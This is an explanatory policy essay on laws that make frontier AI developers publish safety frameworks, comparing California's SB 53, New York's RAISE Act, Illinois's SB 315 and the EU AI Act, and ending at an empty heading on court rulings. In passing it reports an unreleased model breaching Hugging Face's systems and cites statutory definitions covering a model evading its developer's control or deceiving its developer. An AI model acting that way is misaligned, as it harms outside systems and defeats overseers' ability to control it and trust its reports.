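# Requiring AI Developers to Publish Their Decision Criteria, and What Publication Achieves Without Enforcement

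## What a duty to publish decision criteria would require

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risk that state which test results would worry the company, which safeguards it would then want, and who decides. Several legislatures have begun to turn this practice into law. A duty to publish decision criteria legally requires developers to publish the conditions that will determine such decisions. It does not require them to decide well, or even to follow the criteria they publish.

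Suppose a developer publishes a rule that it will not release a model above capability threshold X until safeguard Y has passed an outside test. X might be a score on a test of how well a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws, and Y might be a filter that blocks requests for that kind of help. Months later, the developer's new model scores above X. Nobody outside the company has tested Y, a competitor is about to launch, and the developer releases the model anyway. An outsider's options for responding to the release depend on which of four duties the law imposes.

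### Four duties and one release

If the law requires only publication, a developer that publishes a condition for releasing a model and then releases the model without meeting it has still complied. A journalist can quote the condition and ask why it wasn't met, whereas without publication the release would have looked like any other. But the duty does not prohibit the release. Nor does it stop the developer from rewriting the condition the evening before, unless the law also requires companies to keep old versions public and give reasons for changes.

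Under an adherence duty, a release that violates the developer's published rule is a breach. An outsider can complain about the release itself, and a regulator or court with the right powers can impose a penalty or order the model withdrawn. But the duty binds the developer only to its own rule, so a company that set the threshold X absurdly high could release something dangerous and comply in full. The duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to soften the rule before publication, because every firm commitment is a potential liability. A stricter duty may therefore lead companies to publish less.

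Under a truthfulness duty, compliance depends on what the developer says about the release. If it announces that the model is above X, that Y is untested and that it is going ahead because of a competitor, it has complied. If it states in its launch documents that the release followed its framework, it has breached the duty. The outsider can then demand a correction, and an authority can pursue the false statement without having to prove that the model was dangerous, which would be far harder. The difficult case is a developer that never mentions Y, because whether it has misled anybody depends on how the drafters treated omissions.

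All of this assumes that the outsider knows the model scored above X. The developer ran that test, and its rule requires an outside test of Y but not of X, so it could falsely report a score just under X without being detected. A verification duty would oblige the developer to let someone else check whether it followed the criteria. Without a finding from such a check, the other three duties depend on the developer's candour or on a leak.

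A developer can publish a measure that outsiders cannot check, as a recent OpenAI proposal shows. In November 2026 the company suggested that the industry base shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own models' progress on it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press account that draws on TechCrunch, the values come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

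A legislature can impose any of the four duties without the others, and the AI statutes passed so far combine them in different ways.

### What counts as a criterion

Decision criteria are the conditions a developer says will settle a decision. The rule about X and Y qualifies because a reader who knows the model's score and the result of the outside test can use it to work out what the developer should do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the organisation SaferAI, describes the same structure in risk management terms. The structure pairs a measurable proxy for the level of risk with one for the strength of the safeguards. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. If they cannot, the framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment until they can.

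The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, contained a rule of this kind. OpenAI would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Its baseline allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or below, and to develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or below. Anyone who learned that OpenAI had deployed a model it scored "high" even with safeguards would know that the company had broken its rule.

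By contrast, no set of facts could contradict the sentence "we may consider pausing where appropriate". Even a developer that never thinks about pausing has followed it, because "may" permits not considering. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve company frameworks and found that most used similar phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for significant steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Publishing either the vague sentence or the rule about X and Y would satisfy a bare publication duty, so a law meant to produce usable criteria has to set some minimum for their content.

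Criteria can be more or less precise. OpenAI's 2023 rule was precise at its last step, but the label "medium" depended on how the company interpreted its own tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI conceded that interpreting shared safety standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

A criterion can also include an exception and remain usable, provided the exception has its own conditions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, included an exception for a developer that believes its rivals' progress is unacceptably dangerous. If the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, it might in some scenarios keep scaling up its own models. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it was invoking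 the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. With such a clause, the developer in the example could have released its model without breaking its own rule, but it would have had to make that very uncomfortable admission.

Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors in their frameworks, which could lower standards across the whole industry. This also makes a company's decision harder for outsiders to check, because they need facts about every other company's models.

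### Which decisions are high-impact

A high-impact deployment decision is a choice to release a frontier model, use it internally, widen its access or autonomy, or withhold or pause it, where an error could cause severe harm to people outside the company. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A legislature could reasonably choose a lower threshold, but it needs to set one, or the duty would cover every product update.

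Internal use belongs on the list because a model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The rule about X and Y would not have applied to that incident because it covers only release. The developer could run the model internally for months without testing Y and still comply with the rule.

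METR argued in 2023 that a developer that could not stop a model from helping with biological weapons should not deploy that model, even internally. Company policies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment.

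Decisions about whether to pause are the hardest to observe. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The public knows about both because the companies chose to disclose them. A decision not to pause leaves no trace, since there is no launch or date to ask about. A published criterion for pausing at least gives outsiders grounds to ask why training continued.

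### Accountability without enforcement

Accountability has two parts. Answerability is the obligation to tell others about a decision and give reasons for it. Enforcement is the power of a court or public authority to impose a consequence for a breach.

Without enforcement, no regulator in this example can fine the developer for ignoring its rule, no court can order the model withdrawn, and an injured user cannot sue over the missing test of Y. People can still question the developer. It can give reasons or publicly refuse, and anyone can judge its reasons against the published rule. Those with leverage over the developer can then act on that judgement. Staff can object or leave, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell, and legislators can write the missing law.

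The company's own board also keeps its powers. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei said that Anthropic's policy was a formal directive of its board, which ultimately answered to a panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. He added that an officer was responsible for compliance and that missed safety deadlines should directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products.

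These consequences can be heavy, but unlike with enforcement, nobody is obliged to impose them, and the people a bad release would harm may have no way to do so. A customer who likes the new model has little reason to leave over a skipped test. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This is encouraging, but it leaves open whether companies would respond the same way when launching a model with a competitor close behind. Their willingness to publish may not last either. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued in June 2025 that legislation might become necessary because companies' incentives to disclose could change as models grow more powerful.

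Answerability is also weaker if the outsider has to know what to ask. One remedy is to have the developer report its own departures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments, fellow developers and independent experts about their internal risk procedures, including when those procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. The developer in the example would then disclose the missing test without being asked, but only to those recipients, so customers and the public might never hear of it.

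### From voluntary frameworks to "trust but verify"

The first safety frameworks date from the autumn of 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation where METR began. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR set out what a good one should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The rule about X and Y covers the first four in a single line but omits accountability, which for METR included a way for outsiders to check whether the company was keeping its commitments. OpenAI followed in December with a 27-page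 framework, as Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported.

Neither METR nor Anthropic offered these documents as a replacement for law. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Amodei called his company's policy a prototype for regulation.

Governments took up the practice at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is fairly demanding about what the frameworks should contain. Companies were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they could not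 keep its risks below those thresholds. The text also directly addresses vague criteria: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Of the four duties, the Seoul text includes promises to publish and to adhere. Its commitment on verification is much weaker. Companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a signatory could answer that none do and still comply. The text contains no separate promise of truthfulness and sets no consequence for a breach. Companies could also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and the text names nobody else to decide whether these exceptions apply.

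In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but said regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

California supplied the fullest official argument for going further. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice on governing frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a principle of "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should require them to publish that knowledge and build independent ways to check what they publish.

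Much of the case for a duty to publish is historical. Tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the risks of smoking despite the available evidence. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient without independent verification.

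The history supports some of the four duties better than others. Tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew, which is an argument for truthfulness and verification. The developer in the example may have hidden nothing, but it ignored a rule it had written down. The California report offers less on that problem, mainly the recommendation that policy should give developers incentives to "create and follow through on stated safety practices". The report also acknowledges that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure because they are "diffuse and indirect".

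Some developers have since asked for more than publication. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, which had backed transparency bills in three states, no longer thought them enough and wanted compulsory outside testing and an agency able to block a model. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in binding its rivals, so its complaint should be treated with some caution. Still, its main rivals had been publishing frameworks for well over a year by then, and if a well-informed competitor cannot learn from those documents how the others behave, other readers probably can't either.

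Two questions remain. The first is whether a state can require publication at all, since companies may object that it forces them to speak or to give up secrets. The second is whether publishing a criterion changes what the decision-maker does when departing from it carries no legal consequence. This is harder to study because most AI statutes now in force attach some penalty, so findings about publication without enforcement come mainly from voluntary commitments and from laws outside AI.

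## What the AI disclosure statutes say

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, though companies may still challenge the requirement in court. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union regulates the same companies, but its rules require them to give most of the information to a regulator instead of publishing it.

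The three American laws share "the same core regulatory template", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Long passages match almost word for word, so a close reading of the California text, which AGORA's archive of AI legislation reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also covers most of what is in the other two.

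### Whom California's law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework.

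Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would face no fine under the act for misleading the public about the model's catastrophic risks. Other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place, might still apply. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same gap.

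The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a framework that addressed only harm on OpenAI's scale would miss a large part of what the statute covers.

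### What a framework must say

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Four of them bear directly on the decision to release a model. The developer must describe:

- how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments
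- how it uses third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards
- how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"

A fifth subject is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The remaining subjects are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, incident response and internal governance.

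The rule in the earlier example, which forbids release above capability threshold X until safeguard Y has passed an outside test, would largely meet these requirements, but so would a much weaker document. A developer could describe its thresholds in general terms, explain that senior staff weigh test results and safeguards together before each launch, and add that it consults outside experts where useful. That document would describe an approach but contain no condition that could stop a release, and the act does not require one.

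In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The act penalises failure to publish a "compliant" document, so the attorney general could perhaps argue that a very thin framework does not comply because it describes nothing. That argument would have to rest almost entirely on the word "describes".

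SB 53's list of subjects also covers only some high-impact decisions. It includes release and extensive internal use, though the act does not define "extensive." It does not include pausing development or widening a model's access or autonomy after launch. OpenAI could have deleted the limit on further development from its 2023 framework and still covered every subject on the list.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so it would probably be enough to say that competitors have released similar models. No official has to approve the change, and the developer does not have to keep the old version online.

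The act does not settle whether a developer must still follow its published framework during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose the developer deletes the requirement to test Y on a Monday and releases its model on Tuesday. The public might not see the new framework for another four weeks. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the company on Tuesday, since the duty is to comply with a published framework. The company could answer that the act expressly gives it 30 days to publish a change it has already made.

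### Reporting on each model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report contains some of the facts readers need to judge a release against a framework. For smaller developers, it covers little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

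In the example, the developer would have to summarise the test that put its model above X and disclose how far outsiders were involved. A careful reader with the framework could work out that nobody had tested Y, but the developer does not have to point this out. The report must cover the steps the developer took, and the act does not mention steps the developer skipped. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, proposed that developers report their own failures to follow procedure. The report can also be published at the same time as the model, so even a quick reader may find the omission only after release.

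Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A later investigation could therefore examine what was removed, but the act appoints nobody to review the redactions when the company makes them.

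Internal use stays almost entirely out of public view. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition. If the developer in the example ran its model internally above X for months, the office might learn of it, but the public would not.

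Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too, but the public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if it involved deception of this kind.

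### False statements and broken rules

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not exempt.

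The exemption was another late concession to the bill's opponents. It probably most helps developers whose frameworks are vague, because a company that promised to test its safeguards "as appropriate" can reasonably believe almost any statement that it complied.

A developer that omits a required disclosure is easier to pursue under SB 53 than under a truthfulness duty alone. For example, a transparency report that left out the involvement of outside evaluators would not comply with the statute, even if the omission misled no one.

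The adherence duty goes furthest. The act penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the good-faith exemption does not cover this breach. The developer that releases its model above X with Y untested has therefore broken the law, even if it openly admits what it did and why.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The act does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignored its framework would face one penalty for the release, one for each condition it ignored, or one for each day the model stayed available.

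Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Customers, rivals and people injured by a model cannot sue under the act when a developer ignores its own framework, although the act preserves any claims they have under other laws. The act provides only for a money penalty in these cases and gives the attorney general no express power to have a model withdrawn. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction.

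Employees are in a stronger position than other private parties. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, including by ignoring its own framework. If the company retaliates, they can sue it themselves, seek an injunction and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

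Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. The attorney general may be most likely to learn of a breach like the missing test of Y from an employee who knows about it. Contractors do not have this protection, because legislators removed them from the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York replaced its original 2025 statute with a text much closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate has published, includes the ten subjects, the 30-day rule, the transparency report and the good-faith exemption, but a few changes could turn out to be important.

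A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the statute expressly rules out a private right of action. It has no whistleblower protections of its own.

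New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, at the developers' expense. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office to operate a frontier model in the state, though the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety. Any alternative schedule for the internal risk summaries requires the office's agreement. The office can also make rules to implement the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would serve safety and transparency.

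New York's rule-making power may matter more than the higher fines. In California, how detailed a framework must be depends on the word "describes" until a court or the legislature clarifies it. New York's office could issue a rule defining "in detail", for example by requiring a framework to state which test result, if any, would block a release. It is less clear whether the office could require a developer to have any condition that blocks a release, since its express powers concern implementation and information.

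Illinois adds verification by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law is the first in any state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but lets the developer require that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

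The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, which include following its own framework. If there were material deviations, the report must describe them, explain the rationale and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

In the example, an auditor with access to the test records should then discover that nobody had tested Y, and the developer's reason for going ahead with the release would appear in a public document. This is close to a comply-or-explain rule, under which a company may depart from a standard if it publishes its reasons, except that in Illinois the departure is still a punishable breach.

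The audit takes place only once a year, so the finding could arrive many months after the release. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and redacts the report. Under the May text, even the state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted version. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own criteria but has no mandate to judge whether those criteria are good.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's enacted law has the same penalties as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and that its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. In the May text, the duty to publish a framework starts on the same date. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a summary by the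 legislative tracking service MultiState, reports that this is true in all three states and that none gives private parties a right to sue.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act itself does not require them to publish a safety framework.

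Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework and commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. They give the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

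The EU therefore has the weakest publication duty of the four regimes but by far the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. If the developer in the example had signed the Code, the AI Office would have the full text of its rule and could ask about Y, but a journalist might never learn that the rule existed.

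| Law | Publication | Adherence | Truthfulness | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, with redactions; material changes and reasons within 30 days; report on each model | Yes | Yes, with a good-faith exemption | No routine check; protected staff can report breaches |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but "in detail"; a state office may consider further requirements | Yes | As in California | No routine check |
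| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Yes | As in California | Annual independent audit |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, only where necessary for dealing with systemic risk; full framework goes to the AI Office | Signatories commit to follow their frameworks | Providers can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

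Under the three American laws, the developer writes its own criteria, decides how strict to make them and can revise them. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore be held to different standards. Suppose the first has the rule about X and Y, and the second has a framework under which its leadership "will consider further safeguards" above X. If both release their models with Y untested, the first company has broken the law and could face a penalty. The second has complied, as long as its leadership considered further safeguards. An Illinois auditor would report a material deviation at the first company and possibly nothing at the second.

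On this point the laws penalise the company that made the firmer promise. The main provision that offsets this is the requirement to describe how a framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If most of the industry adopted firm release conditions, the company with the weaker promise would at least have to say how it dealt with them, but it could describe the standard without adopting it. The Commission is in a better position because the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk applies whatever a company has written, so a lax framework is not in itself a defence.

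### The dispute over verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 lacks systematic verification, and the text supports the objection. A large developer must disclose how far third parties took part in its assessments, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal risk summaries, but the act gives it no express power to inspect a company's records or test a model. A breach will normally be discovered only if the company's own documents reveal it, an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

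Legislators chose to remove third-party audits from SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required them, as SB 1047 would have. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting only in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

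The fullest defence of the Californian approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report Ziosi wrote with a group led by Scott Singer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* starts from a dilemma for legislatures. Because AI changes so quickly, acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and later laws can draw on that evidence.

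There is a reasonable case for letting developers write the first version of their criteria. If California had fixed X and Y in statute in 2025, it might well have chosen the wrong test or an obsolete safeguard. A range of published frameworks also lets legislators compare approaches before making any compulsory.

It is a much weaker case for leaving out verification. An audit also produces evidence, and that evidence is more reliable than a company's summary of its own results. Ziosi and her co-authors write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 mostly empowers them to receive reports. They also accept that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their view on the need for more checking is therefore close to that of the law's critics.

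The better argument against immediate audits is that a state cannot require audits that nobody is competent to perform. This supports delaying the requirement, as the 2030 date did and as Illinois did by setting its start date at 2028, but not removing it. If Illinois finds enough qualified auditors by 2028, California will find it hard to argue that requiring audits was premature.

The report's contributors know the subject well, but some of them helped to design the system they defend or now work with it. Singer also helped to write the 2025 California report on which SB 53 draws. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic. These ties give them a stake in the system but are no reason to dismiss their argument.

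### Federal proposals

A federal statute could change the content of frameworks or displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state rule. The May text of the Illinois bill would allow a federal substitute for the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

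Dean Ball, who advised the Carnegie group and now works at OpenAI, has drafted a federal statute that defines a framework as including criteria for pausing. A document that never mentions pausing can satisfy the publication duty in California, New York and Illinois, but it could not under Ball's definition. The definition alone would not determine how firm the criteria had to be. A promise to pause "if leadership considers it necessary" is arguably a criterion, and it would be as hard to break as the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks.

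OpenAI's suggestion of shared capability thresholds would address the problem of the two companies more directly, because neither could avoid the rule by setting X higher than its rival. But the developers would need to agree on a measure that outsiders can check, and outsiders cannot check the perplexity values OpenAI offered.

Critics also want the federal government to publish its criteria for reviewing frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which they say it has not done. If so, a developer preparing for a review cannot know which results would count against its model, and the public cannot tell whether two companies were treated the same. Some of the criteria may be sensitive, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons could help an attacker. SB 53 already addresses this problem by allowing redactions in published documents, with a reason stated for each, and a government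 could do the same.

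## Court rulings on forced publication

An American state can probably make a developer publish the release criteria it already uses. Picking the topics the developer must write about is legally riskier, and the state would probably lose in court if it demanded the developer's opinion on how much risk is acceptable. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by the end of November 2026, so most of the evidence comes from disclosure laws on other subjects.

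### How strictly courts review a disclosure law

The outcome of most of these cases depends on which of three tests the court applies. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case about social media, describes all three. Strict scrutiny is the hardest to pass, and few laws do. It is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone says. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which means the state must use a less restrictive law if one would serve that interest.

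Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a transaction or communicates its terms. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny, upholding a law if it directly advances a substantial government interest without burdening more speech than it needs to.

The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several lower courts have since accepted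 purposes other than preventing deception.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Zauderer test in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It added that it was not questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products. A developer's release criteria concern its own product, which would help a state defend a publication requirement, but it is less clear that the criteria are uncontroversial.

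### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms of service publicly and to report to the attorney general twice a year on those terms and how they enforced them. Each report had to state whether the company defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances to the list. A company that had definitions had to supply them, describe its policies on each category and count the posts it had flagged and acted on. A company could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day for omissions or misstatements.

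Moderation policies are private decision criteria, much like a safety framework, because a company writes them to decide when to remove content. AB 587 required companies to disclose their rules on hate speech if they had any, but did not require them to have such rules. The trial judge thought this made the reports factual and uncontroversial, and he refused to block the law. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, appealed. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the company.

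The reports were not advertisements, and companies had no economic motive to write them. Smith also distinguished a company's terms of service, which might be commercial speech, from its opinions about its policies and its reasons for them, which were "different in character and kind". A company that explained to the state what it counted as hate speech or misinformation was taking a position on a heated political question. When California answered that it only wanted transparency, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He gave the example of a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users might want that information, but their interest would not make it commercial speech.

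The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that AB 587 could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could have informed consumers through a narrower requirement, such as making companies disclose whether they moderated a category without making them define it, but he did not promise that such a law would be constitutional.

The case settled in February 2025. California accepted that the contested provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed not to enforce them. The duty to post terms of service remained, since X had not appealed on that point. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could require companies to describe their enforcement methods without reference to particular kinds of content, and much of an AI publication duty would raise that same question.

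X had argued that the reports would stir up public controversy and so push companies to change their policies. In a footnote, Smith agreed that companies would face a backlash whatever they disclosed, and wrote that the court considered these effects but not whether officials had intended them. Unenforced criteria are supposed to influence developers mainly through public pressure, so a state may help challengers by showing that its law will work.

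### Risk assessments, minerals and climate

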